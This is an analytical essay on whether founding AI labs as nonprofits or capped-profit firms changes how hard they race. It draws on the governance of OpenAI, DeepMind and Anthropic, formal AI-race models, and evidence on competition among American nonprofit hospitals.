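# Nonprofit founding of AI labs as a test of whether ownership form changes race behavior

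## Ownership forms, racing, and what would count as a test

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence, and people at all three have tried to keep ordinary business incentives from governing how they build it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. DeepMind's founders sold their London start-up to Google in 2014, then tried for years to win a nonprofit-like legal form inside it, and failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and later added a trust that elects directors. Lévesque (2026) compares the three companies' legal structures in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and finds the same thesis behind all of them, that AI will affect society too much for purely corporate incentives to steer it.

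The three now compete at the frontier, the level of the most capable AI models. Their history looks like a test of whether removing or limiting profit changes how hard a developer races. How good a test it is depends on what the founders removed, which differed in each case and was sometimes rather little.

### The two rights that make up ownership

An ownership form is the legal arrangement that determines who may receive an organisation's surplus and who appoints its directors. In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) defines a firm's owners as the people who hold both control rights and the residual claim. Control rights let them appoint and remove directors and approve major decisions such as a merger. The residual claim entitles them to whatever is left of the firm's income after its costs and debts. Most firms give both rights to the same people because, according to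 Hansmann, people who control a firm without a right to its earnings have little incentive to maximise them. Hansmann considers this weak incentive a drawback, but anyone who sets up an AI lab as a nonprofit is in effect betting that it is a benefit for this technology.

In an ordinary company the shareholders hold both rights, though not always in equal measure. Founders of technology companies often sell shares with few votes to the public and keep most of the control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a count by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders who keep control this way usually own a lot of stock too, so they still get richer when the company does.

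A subsidiary is a company owned by another company, its parent. Hansmann points out that a parent that owns all of a subsidiary can appoint its own employees as directors, giving it as much control as if the two firms had merged. The separate legal identity matters mainly to creditors, who cannot pursue the parent for a failed subsidiary's debts. DeepMind is this kind of subsidiary within Google, and having its own name and offices gave it no legal independence.

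A nonprofit may earn a surplus and pay good salaries, but it may not distribute the surplus to owners or insiders. Nobody has the residual claim, and the directors typically choose their own successors. A nonprofit may also own a for-profit subsidiary. Eldar and Orberg call this nonprofit control when the nonprofit has decisive influence over the subsidiary, usually through a majority of the votes or the power to appoint the board. Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex all have parents of this sort, so the arrangement is not new, and large firms use it too.

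OpenAI (2019) announced a new variant, the capped-profit company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The cap would limit returns only if the company was extremely successful. Below it, investors gained from each further dollar of profit as they would in an ordinary company. OpenAI's years under this form are therefore a fair test of nonprofit control but a poor test of removing profit.

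A public benefit corporation, or PBC, changes what directors must consider. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders keep their whole residual claim and, unless the company arranges otherwise, the power to elect the directors.

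Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and hold a special class of stock, Class T, that elects directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design as outside counsel, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees could at first choose one of five directors, rising in stages to three. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can rewrite the arrangement without the trustees' consent. When it listed on the stock market, the company also issued a single share to an entity owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not pick. Neither Class T stock nor the founders' share carries economic rights, although the founders also own ordinary stock. Public trading began on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews'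 *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

OpenAI is now also a PBC, but a nonprofit has the oversight role that a trust has at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the OpenAI Foundation, the successor to the original nonprofit, appoints every director of the for-profit company. *November Update*, from the campaign group Not For Private Gain, adds that the Foundation can halt the release of a model. The profit cap is gone. The Foundation holds a stake of about 26%, and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that a separate class of share would leave it in control of the board even if it sold that stake. According to figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion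 at the end of 2025. The Foundation therefore gains financially when the company it can restrain rises in value, whereas Anthropic's trust gains nothing from a higher share price.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call people in these positions mission guardians, meaning self-appointed individuals who may override investors for the sake of a company's mission. They know of only three firms that have combined such guardians with investors whose interests plainly conflicted with the mission. The third is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

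The table shows which ownership form each lab had and when. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* gives the dates of the company's nonprofit and for-profit arm, and Fried and Reiter date its change to a PBC to October 2025.

| Lab | Years | Form | Who may receive the surplus | Who appoints the directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015–2019 | Nonprofit | Nobody | The board itself |
| OpenAI | 2019–2025 | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | Investors and staff up to the cap, then the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board has control |
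| OpenAI | From October 2025 | PBC under a nonprofit | Shareholders, including the OpenAI Foundation | The OpenAI Foundation |
| DeepMind | 2010–2014 | Ordinary company | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| DeepMind | From 2014 | Subsidiary | Google or its parent, Alphabet | The parent company |
| Anthropic | 2021–2023 | PBC | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Anthropic | From 2023 | PBC with a trust | Shareholders | The trust, at first one director and later a majority; voting stockholders elect the rest |

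Only the first row describes a lab in which nobody could claim the profit. It covers about three years, ending before OpenAI had much to sell.

### Racing is more than speed

Racing means developing or releasing AI faster, or with less caution, than a developer would choose if it had no rivals. Nobody can observe what a lab would have done without rivals, but a definition that left out this comparison would measure only speed. A lab with no competitors might still work very fast because chips had become cheaper or because its staff believed that AI would soon cure diseases. It might also grow enormous because customers liked the product. But a small lab well behind the leaders could be racing hard if it skipped tests to catch up.

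*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a proposal for joint safety research, raises the same idea of a shifted baseline. It warns that fierce competition may distort how companies weigh the costs and benefits of responsible development. Showing this distortion requires evidence that a rival's presence changed a decision. For example, a lab might cut its testing short after a competitor announces a launch date, or relax a published safety rule and cite competition as the reason.

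Developers sometimes come close to saying that they would move more slowly if their competitors did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a declaration that it will not slow frontier development on its own, and that most of what it proposes for pacing the technology has to apply to the whole industry. If that reading is right, Anthropic would accept a slower pace alongside other developers than it will accept alone, and "racing" refers to the gap between the two. This is still weak evidence, because an offer to slow down when everyone else does requires nothing of the company until they do.

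### Four explanations and what each predicts

If a lab gives up profit and then keeps racing or stops, what we should conclude depends on why labs race. The literature on these companies offers at least four explanations.

The most familiar explanation is that the claim to profit drives racing. Whoever ships first wins the customers, so people who own a share of the profits will press for early release and short testing. Removing that claim should then make a lab slower or more careful, and restoring it should reverse the effect. OpenAI restored a capped claim in 2019 and lifted the cap in 2025, so racing should increase after each date. Employees with equity should also argue for speed more often than colleagues without it. If neither pattern appeared, the explanation would be in doubt, though perhaps not refuted, since a nonprofit's staff can still earn high salaries and become famous for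 being first.

Another answer is that labs race because they need capital, whatever their ownership form. Lévesque argues that AI companies must keep raising money to cover the rising cost of training and running their systems, and that this eventually pulls all of them toward the market. OpenAI gave much the same reason for changing its form in 2019. It expected to need billions of dollars for staff and compute (the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models), and it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission. On this account, a lab that gives up profit can either live within its donations and fall behind the frontier, or keep up by giving its backers what they ask for, which may be future profits, early access to models or a say in decisions. Racing should then depend on how much money a lab needs and how much it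 relies on its backers, and a change of legal form alone should make little difference. A nonprofit with a very large unconditional gift should feel little pressure to race.

Profit and capital are hard to separate as explanations, because investors usually supply capital in exchange for a share of profit. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, it had to take him back within days. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) attributes the reversal to Microsoft, a powerful investor and supplier, and to a workforce that the company could not replace. Employees with equity had a claim on profit to protect. Microsoft did too, but it also provided things that OpenAI could not easily do without. The episode therefore fits the profit explanation and the capital explanation about equally well. The order of events is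 more helpful. By its own account in 2019, OpenAI had already decided to scale up much faster than planned, and it presented its new ownership form as the way to pay for that. This suggests that the decision to speed up came before the profit incentive, though the account should be treated with a little caution because future investors were bound to read it.

Labs may also race because their leaders do not want a less trusted rival to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. This motive does not depend on profit, and a nonprofit may feel it more strongly, because a shareholder who expects a rival to win can buy the rival's stock, while a charity that expects the rival's victory to be a catastrophe cannot protect itself that way. If this motive drives racing, removing profit should leave racing unchanged or increase it, and a lab's pace should respond more to news of competitors'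 progress than to its own funding. The lab should also slow down when it trusts the leader. OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises this in its stop-and-assist clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 OpenAI repeated that it would merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors then received nothing. If distrust is the real motive, whether OpenAI stops competing depends on whether its leaders ever judge that a rival qualifies.

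The last answer is that leaders' convictions matter more than form. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders think the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Founders who believe that will push for the frontier under any charter. Hwang and Lund (2025) argue more generally in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that a shared purpose can take the place of shareholder control, which explains why some nonprofits do well in business. If they are right, a nonprofit whose members share a purpose might work as fast as any company. A lab's conduct should then change when its leaders change, but not when only its legal form does, and two labs with the same form but different leaders should behave differently. Fear of a rival is also a conviction, so this explanation has to be separated from rivalry itself. Rivalry explains the racing if other sensible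 people in the same position would also have raced; otherwise, the particular leaders explain it.

These accounts can all be partly true, and they can reinforce one another. Leaders who fear a rival want to be at the frontier, which is expensive. Investors provide the money in return for a share of the profits, and the lab then also has profits to protect. In that sequence, founding the lab as a nonprofit delays the profit motive but does not prevent it.

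### Why three labs are a weak test

A good experiment would randomly assign ownership forms to several dozen labs of similar wealth and skill, prevent them from changing form afterwards, and allow no contact between them. The historical record includes only three labs and meets none of these conditions.

Labs are hard to compare by ownership form, first because their founders chose the form. Hansmann expects the forms we observe to result from deliberate choice and market selection, and both distort the comparison. People who pick a form that limits profit probably differ from people who do not, so if their labs turned out to be more careful, the founders might be the reason rather than the form. The bias could also run the other way, because a founder who thinks AGI is near may be both more worried about it and more eager to build it. So if such labs race as hard as the rest, that would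 not show that form has no effect. The labs also differed in how freely they chose. Fried and Reiter observe that Anthropic adopted its guardians on purpose, while OpenAI's came with its origin as a nonprofit supervised by two states, and it could not easily shed them.

Labs' ownership forms also changed when much else was changing. OpenAI moved away from a pure nonprofit just as it concluded that progress required far more computing power. A comparison of its conduct before and after 2019 therefore mixes the effects of the new form, the new technical outlook and the new money.

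The labs also influence one another. They hire from one another and respond to one another's releases, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic. If one profit-seeking competitor moves quickly, a nonprofit that would have been slow by itself may speed up to match, and its ownership form will seem to have had no effect. Fried and Reiter make a related point about guardians. They think guardians at only one or two firms will do society little good, because unguarded firms will rush to take the opportunities that guarded firms give up. At best, the three labs show what happens when only some developers limit profit, which leaves open what would happen if all of them did.

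Another difficulty is that these three labs were selected because they reached the frontier. A nonprofit that declined to race, or could not afford to, would not be among them, so the sample leaves out the cases in which giving up profit may have mattered most.

DeepMind is the nearest available comparison case because its leaders had aims like those at OpenAI and Anthropic but worked inside an ordinary company. Its founders wanted a structure that would limit Google's control and never received it. If DeepMind raced no harder than the other two labs, that would count against the view that the claim to profit is what matters. The match is far from exact, though, because Google could fund DeepMind from its own earnings, which left DeepMind with less need to court outside investors. A difference between DeepMind and OpenAI could therefore come from either the ownership form or Google's funding.

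## What formal models of a technology race predict when profit is removed

Researchers can change a lab's motives in a formal model while keeping everything else about the race the same, which they can't do with the historical record. Because a model's results follow from its assumptions, it can test whether an explanation of racing is consistent, but not whether it is true of any actual lab.

### A race in which caution costs speed

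*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a small model that papers on AI races still cite. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

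A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. The model has no separate term for money. Any financial reason to prefer one's own victory is part of e, so removing profit means lowering e.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety level s. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level below s − d, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − d. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e, for an expected value of s(1 − e). The follower does better by overtaking when s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can therefore stay ahead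 only if it sets s at d/e or below. If d/e is 1 or more, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

With a lead of d = 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity e | Highest safety the leader can keep | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader chose s = 0.5, the follower would expect 0.25 from losing and almost 0.3 from winning, so it would cut its precautions and overtake. At s = 0.4, the follower would expect 0.2 either way, so it would gain nothing by overtaking.

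Armstrong and colleagues derive the same bound, then average over all the gaps that could arise by chance. In their formula, for two teams and μ = 1, lowering both teams' enmity from e = 1 to e = 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to about 42%. Adding a third team at e = 1 raises the risk from 67% to 75%, which counts against founding a new lab to make the race safer.

### The follower's motives limit the leader

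The calculation gives all teams the same enmity, although a footnote in the paper mentions that teams could differ. The rest of this paragraph extends the model to that case. The derivation compared only the follower's payoffs, so the bound is d divided by the follower's e, whatever the leader's e is.

Suppose the leader becomes a nonprofit and its enmity falls from 1 to 0, while the follower's stays at 1. The leader still cannot stay ahead at any safety level above 0.2. A leader that cares only about preventing a disaster still has a good reason to win, because it can do so while being up to 0.2 safer than the follower, whatever safety level the follower picks. So each time the follower cuts its precautions, the leader cuts its own to stay ahead. It ends up at 0.2, the same safety level it would have reached with an enmity of 1.

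If the follower's enmity falls to 0.2 instead, the leader can take every precaution. In this model, changing one lab's ownership form helps when that lab is in second place. Some evidence suggests that the pressure comes from followers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Risk preferences alone did not explain their choices. However, the game was stylised, and the players had no boards or investors to answer to.

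### Profit is only part of enmity

A lab may dislike a rival's victory because it would lose money, or because it distrusts what the rival would do with a powerful AI that works as intended. A further extension of the model splits this dislike, e, into a money part m and a distrust part t, so that e = m + t. Giving up profit removes at most m.

A follower 0.2 behind the leader with m = 0.4 and t = 0.1 has an enmity of 0.5, which limits the leader's safety level to 0.4. If the follower gives up profit, its enmity drops to 0.1 and the leader can be fully safe. If instead m = 0.1 and t = 0.4, giving up profit lowers enmity only from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the leader's safety only from 0.4 to 0.5. A nonprofit follower at the same distance with no money at stake and t = 0.8 would limit the leader's safety to 0.25, below the 0.4 that either company allowed before giving up profit.

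Suspecting a rival of carelessness has a similar effect even when t is zero. If a follower values safe AI equally no matter who builds it, but believes the leader's true chance of success is half what the leader reports, it expects s/2 from losing and nearly s − 0.2 from winning. It therefore overtakes whenever s is above 0.4, just as it would if its enmity were 0.5. An altruistic lab that fears its rivals can race as hard as a company that wants its rivals' customers. Nobody has measured m or t for a real lab, so we cannot use the model to tell which of these cases describes OpenAI or Anthropic.

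### Leaving the race

A lab that does not mind losing can also drop out, which would do more good than becoming less greedy. If the follower with e = 0.5 stays in, it loses anyway, and the leader's safety of 0.4 is worth 0.2 to it. If it left for good, the leader would have no competitor and could choose s = 1, which the follower would value at 0.5, so even a moderately hostile follower would gain by quitting.

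The follower's promise to stop works only if the leader believes it. Once the leader has relaxed to s = 1, the follower could return, overtake at a safety level just under 0.8, and expect nearly 0.8 instead of 0.5. This temptation disappears only if the follower's enmity is 0.2 or less. So a lab can credibly promise to stop if it is indifferent to losing, but otherwise it needs something to bind it. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause is such a promise.

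An indifferent leader could also withdraw. Against a follower with e = 1, its expected payoff from staying and winning is 0.2. If it withdrew, the follower would be alone and would choose s = 1, since disaster hurts the follower as well. But a leader that suspected the follower of carelessness would have a reason to stay.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and believable restraint matters here too. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off, according to an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. The paper also considers a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed, and finds that it could make private competitors more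 cautious. That project is the closest any of these models comes to varying ownership. A donor-funded lab might have the same effect, but only if its rivals were sure that it would keep putting safety first and that its money would last.

### When cooperation pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all at OpenAI when they wrote it, ask when companies would choose caution without anyone forcing them. They treat each company as choosing between developing responsibly and cutting corners, without knowing for certain what the other will do. Five conditions favour responsible development:

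- confidence that the other company will be careful too
- large gains when both are careful
- a small loss from being careful alone
- little advantage from exploiting a careful rival
- a heavy loss when both cut corners

In an invented example, a company gets 3 if both it and its rival are careful, 0 if it alone is careful, 4 if it alone cuts corners, and 1 if both cut corners. Cutting corners is then better whatever the rival does. If giving up profit lowers the 4 to 2, being careful is better as long as the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. But if the company also regards losing to a reckless rival as a disaster, worth −4 instead of 0, it needs to be more than 83% confident. Fear of losing can therefore make cooperation much harder to reach even after profit is removed.

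Askell and colleagues argue that motives other than profit will rarely push against responsible development, so they treat the purely profit-driven company as a worst case. This is plausible for motives such as not wanting to hurt users, but less so for fear of a rival. They themselves note, citing Armstrong's model, that enmity makes losing worse. They also expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close together. Competition law may be another obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* reports that Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to clarify which kinds of safety coordination the law permits between companies.

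### Taking away the prize

Recent models describe the winner's prize in more detail. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs in the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but the lab bears only part of the danger its speed adds, because a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

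In the main scenario, racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the prize no longer depends on arriving early, they put in 0.33% and take 55 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 12%. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff lowers it to about 6%. Competition for the prize seems to account for nearly all the extra risk. However, Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at 50%, so much of the result is built in. The prize also matters less if the danger is smaller. With a 25% chance of catastrophe under racing, removing the contest for the prize closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the main scenario. Both figures would be lower if each lab first had to bear the full danger of its own research.

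These results come from removing the contest for all three labs. When only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound everyone. By the same equations, a single lab that placed no value on the prize would choose a research share of 0.33% whatever its rivals did, so its restraint should achieve about as much. One unselfish lab does more good here than an unselfish leader does in Armstrong's model, because every lab's research adds danger, not just the winner's. The benefit is still modest, and it depends on how rivals respond. Fried and Reiter expect unguarded firms to move in where guarded ones hold back, and in Gan's model rivals may speed up slightly if the prize is small enough.

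A developer can care about catastrophe and still want the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) models two players who decide when to deploy AGI, and both suffer if either one's system causes a disaster. Because a disaster harms a player equally whether it goes first or second, the risk doesn't affect that choice, and each player deploys too early even though it fully accounts for the harm to itself. This result assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting made the rival wait too, the danger would again be a reason to wait. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, which makes coming second less bad. OpenAI's profit cap did not do this, since it promised nothing to the labs that OpenAI beat.

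Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result with firms that care only about profit. Two firms continuously adjust their speed and can respond to each other, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and they can hold their pace to that of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either behavior can persist, so two identical pairs of firms with identical owners might behave differently. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses. A weaker profit motive might therefore help, although firms in this model can restrain themselves without it.

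They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues find the opposite, that teams take the fewest risks when none knows how capable any team is, including itself. Their teams choose a safety level once and cannot punish a rival later, so knowing that the race is close only gives them a reason to take more risks with safety. Real labs compete again with every release, so the repeated model is more realistic here.

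*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition may lead firms to deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also lead them to hold back so they can free-ride on what a rival learns from its experiments.

### Where the capability comes from

These models leave out most of what section 1 called the capital explanation. Armstrong's model assigns capability at random, compute grows by itself in Gan's, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms pay nothing directly for development. No lab has to persuade investors, and each is a single decision-maker, with no employees who might leave for a rival that offers equity. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do make resources scarce, and find that when there are only a few firms, giving each more resources can make the outcome safer, because each then has enough for both speed and safety. But they treat the amount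 of resources as given, whereas a lab that gives up profit may find it harder to raise money.

Armstrong's model gives a rough idea of how the funding lost by giving up profit could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on which lab loses it. Suppose a leading lab is 0.2 ahead of a follower, with enmity e = 0.5, and becoming a nonprofit reduces its capability by 0.1 because investors go elsewhere. Its lead shrinks to 0.1, and the safety level it can keep while still winning falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If the follower becomes the nonprofit and loses the 0.1 instead, the lead grows to 0.3 and the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, even before counting any fall in the follower's enmity.

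## What other industries show about nonprofits under competition

The formal models show what could happen if a lab cared less about money, but not how much less a real nonprofit cares. American hospitals give a rough idea. According to Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey*, almost 3,000 of the country's roughly 5,000 community hospitals are nonprofit, more than 1,000 are investor-owned, and state or local governments own the rest. Many of them compete for the same patients, so researchers can compare ownership forms across thousands of organisations instead of three.

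### Why a nonprofit would compete

Hansmann explains nonprofits as a response to what economists call contract failure, in which customers cannot judge what they are buying. Someone who pays a relief organisation to feed people abroad never sees the meals, so a for-profit supplier could deliver fewer than it promised and keep the difference. A nonprofit has less reason to cheat because it has no owners to give the difference to, and people may prefer it for that reason. Medicine has the same problem. *For-Profit Hospitals Have Thrived Because of Generous Public Reimbursement Schemes*, a multi-country case study, cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that patients have to rely on trustworthy agents because they know so much less than the people treating them.

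The theory fits AI only in part. A lab's customers can usually tell whether a model writes working code, but not whether the developer took enough care to prevent a disaster, and many of the people a disaster would hurt are not customers. A nonprofit lab may therefore deserve more trust on safety without gaining any business from it. Donors fit Hansmann's theory better, since they pay for a benefit to other people and may never be able to check that it was delivered.

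Contract failure explains why people might trust a nonprofit, but not what its managers want. In a 1970 model, the economist Joseph Newhouse assumed that a nonprofit hospital maximises a weighted mix of the quantity and quality of its care. According to Healthcare Economist's summary of the theory, the hospital keeps expanding until its profit is zero. Suppose a hospital's heart unit earns $10 million a year more than it costs. An investor-owned hospital could pay this money to shareholders, while Newhouse's nonprofit would spend it on better equipment or another ward. Either hospital would lose the $10 million if a rival took the heart patients, so both have reason to compete for them.

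The economist Burton Weisbrod proposed instead that a nonprofit maximises the output of the whole market it works in, an account that *What drives different treatment choices* discusses alongside Newhouse's. A hospital with this aim would not mind losing heart patients to a competent neighbour, and would put its effort into whatever the neighbour neglected. A lab with Newhouse's aims would race even without shareholders, because it would want its own models to be the best and most widely used. If it had Weisbrod's aims, it would want good AI to exist whoever built it, and could keep a promise like OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause.

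### How hospitals respond to money

In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, Duggan (2000) studied how California's hospitals reacted when a government programme gave them a new financial incentive to treat poor patients. Nonprofit hospitals responded as strongly as for-profit ones, and Duggan concluded that the people running them were no more altruistic. The programme paid out several billion dollars in its first five years, but virtually none of it went into additional medical care, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care*, and the health of the poor did not improve.

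Public hospitals behaved differently, because local governments tended to cut their subsidies when their revenues rose, which gave them less reason to seek more revenue. The nonprofits could keep what they earned, and this apparently mattered more than whether they had shareholders. Duggan's design is fairly strong, since hospitals of all three kinds faced the same new incentive, but it covers only one programme in one state.

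Ownership has more effect on which services a hospital offers. Horwitz (2005) used data on every urban acute-care hospital in the United States from 1988 to 2000 and sorted more than thirty services by profitability. For-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services and government hospitals the most likely to offer unprofitable ones, with nonprofits often in between. For-profits also responded more than the others to changes in a service's profitability, which is hard to reconcile with Duggan's findings. Perhaps a hospital's mission influences decisions to open or close a service more than decisions to accept extra money for patients it could already treat.

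Horwitz and the economist Austin Nichols later studied about 2,500 urban hospitals, using data up to 2019. Healthcare Dive reports that nonprofits were 6.2 percentage points more likely than comparable for-profits to offer relatively unprofitable services, such as psychiatric care, and government hospitals were 9 points more likely. Every type of hospital was still more likely to offer a service if it paid well. If AI labs behave similarly, a nonprofit lab might do somewhat more safety research that earns nothing, while competing to build the most capable model much as any company would.

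The same study found that nonprofits behave more like for-profits as the for-profit share of their local market rises, according to a newsletter from the journal Health Affairs. This counts against Weisbrod's model, in which a nonprofit surrounded by for-profits should concentrate on the services they neglect. The cause is uncertain, but *Rural Hospital Ownership* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2011) offers two possible reasons. For-profits may take the best-paying patients, leaving nonprofits to make up the lost revenue, or some markets may simply favour commercial behaviour whoever owns the hospitals. If lost revenue is the reason, the hospital evidence supports the capital explanation of racing, because a nonprofit then copies its competitors to stay solvent. The researchers, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *For-profit urban hospitals less likely to carry unprofitable service lines*, observed that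 most nonprofit hospitals have small or negative margins, and that they cut unprofitable services after the 2008 stock market collapse.

A nonprofit might also compete for the same business but take more care over it. The evidence from hospitals is mixed. *Hospital ownership and cost and quality of care* (2001) followed patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, after the onset of four common conditions. Ownership made no difference to their survival, their physical and mental functioning or where they ended up living, although for-profit hospitals cost Medicare more. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals reported unsafe staffing levels, compared with 54% at nonprofits. Some of this gap may be due to the type of hospital, since fewer of the for-profits were large or major teaching institutions.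 The nearest equivalent to staffing at an AI lab would be the people and time it gives to testing, but nobody can yet check whether extra testing prevented a catastrophe the way researchers can check whether better staffing saves patients.

Horwitz also reviewed the wider literature in a chapter for the third edition of *The Nonprofit Sector: A Research Handbook*. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, Horwitz rejects the charge that nonprofit hospitals have become "for-profits in disguise". The service data partly support this view, since they show a real but modest difference between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. That difference seems to shrink where for-profit competition is strongest, which is the condition most like the AI frontier.

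Hospitals that change owners resemble OpenAI more closely than hospitals that don't. According to Fierce Healthcare, researchers found that hospitals recently bought by private equity firms took up profitable services and technologies faster. But these firms choose which hospitals to buy, and they may bring money as well as a stronger profit motive. Comparing OpenAI before and after 2019 has the same weakness.

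### The medical arms race

*Strategic management in local hospital markets* describes how a hospital may copy its rivals' services to draw patients away from them, which can lead to a "medical arms race". Surgical robots are an expensive example. *Expanding Robotic-Assisted Surgery in Gynecology* cites a 2016 study in which patients at hospitals in competitive regional markets were more likely to have robot-assisted operations. Patients often take new technology as a sign of good care, and a robot helps a hospital recruit surgeons who want to use one. Hospitals face this pressure to attract patients and surgeons even if they have no shareholders. A nonprofit AI lab would face similar pressure, because customers compare models and researchers want the best equipment.

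Nonprofit status could even speed up such a race. *Assessment of Out-of-Pocket Costs for Robotic Cancer Surgery in US Adults* suggests, without measuring the effect, that nonprofits may buy robots sooner because they can borrow on tax-exempt terms. Ownership form changes the supply of capital as well as the motive for using it. But hospitals can borrow partly because patients and insurers already pay them, and a young AI lab with little revenue has much less to offer a lender.

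*Adoption of large-scale medical equipment*, a German study of three types of scanner, found that hospitals adopted them at a lower rate when they had more competitors and when those competitors were closer, though the total number of scanners kept rising. A second scanner in a town has to share patients with the first, so one hospital's purchase can make a neighbour's pointless. AI developers sell worldwide, and a better model can take customers from an older one almost immediately, so a rival's investment probably deters them less.

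None of these equipment studies isolates the effect of ownership. They suggest that an industry made up mostly of nonprofits can still race, but not that each nonprofit races as hard as a for-profit company would.

### Ben & Jerry's and the risk of doing too much

Unlike nonprofit hospitals, OpenAI and Anthropic have shareholders to override. So does Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker with progressive politics that Fried and Reiter group with them. Ben & Jerry's share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak when Unilever, a consumer-goods group, bought the company in 2000. To get the deal, Unilever accepted an 11-seat board on which nine independent directors chose their own successors, and only those nine could remove any of them. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

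For two decades Unilever and the directors settled their conflicts in private, and the directors sometimes won. The directors say Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after they objected that closing it would go against the mission.

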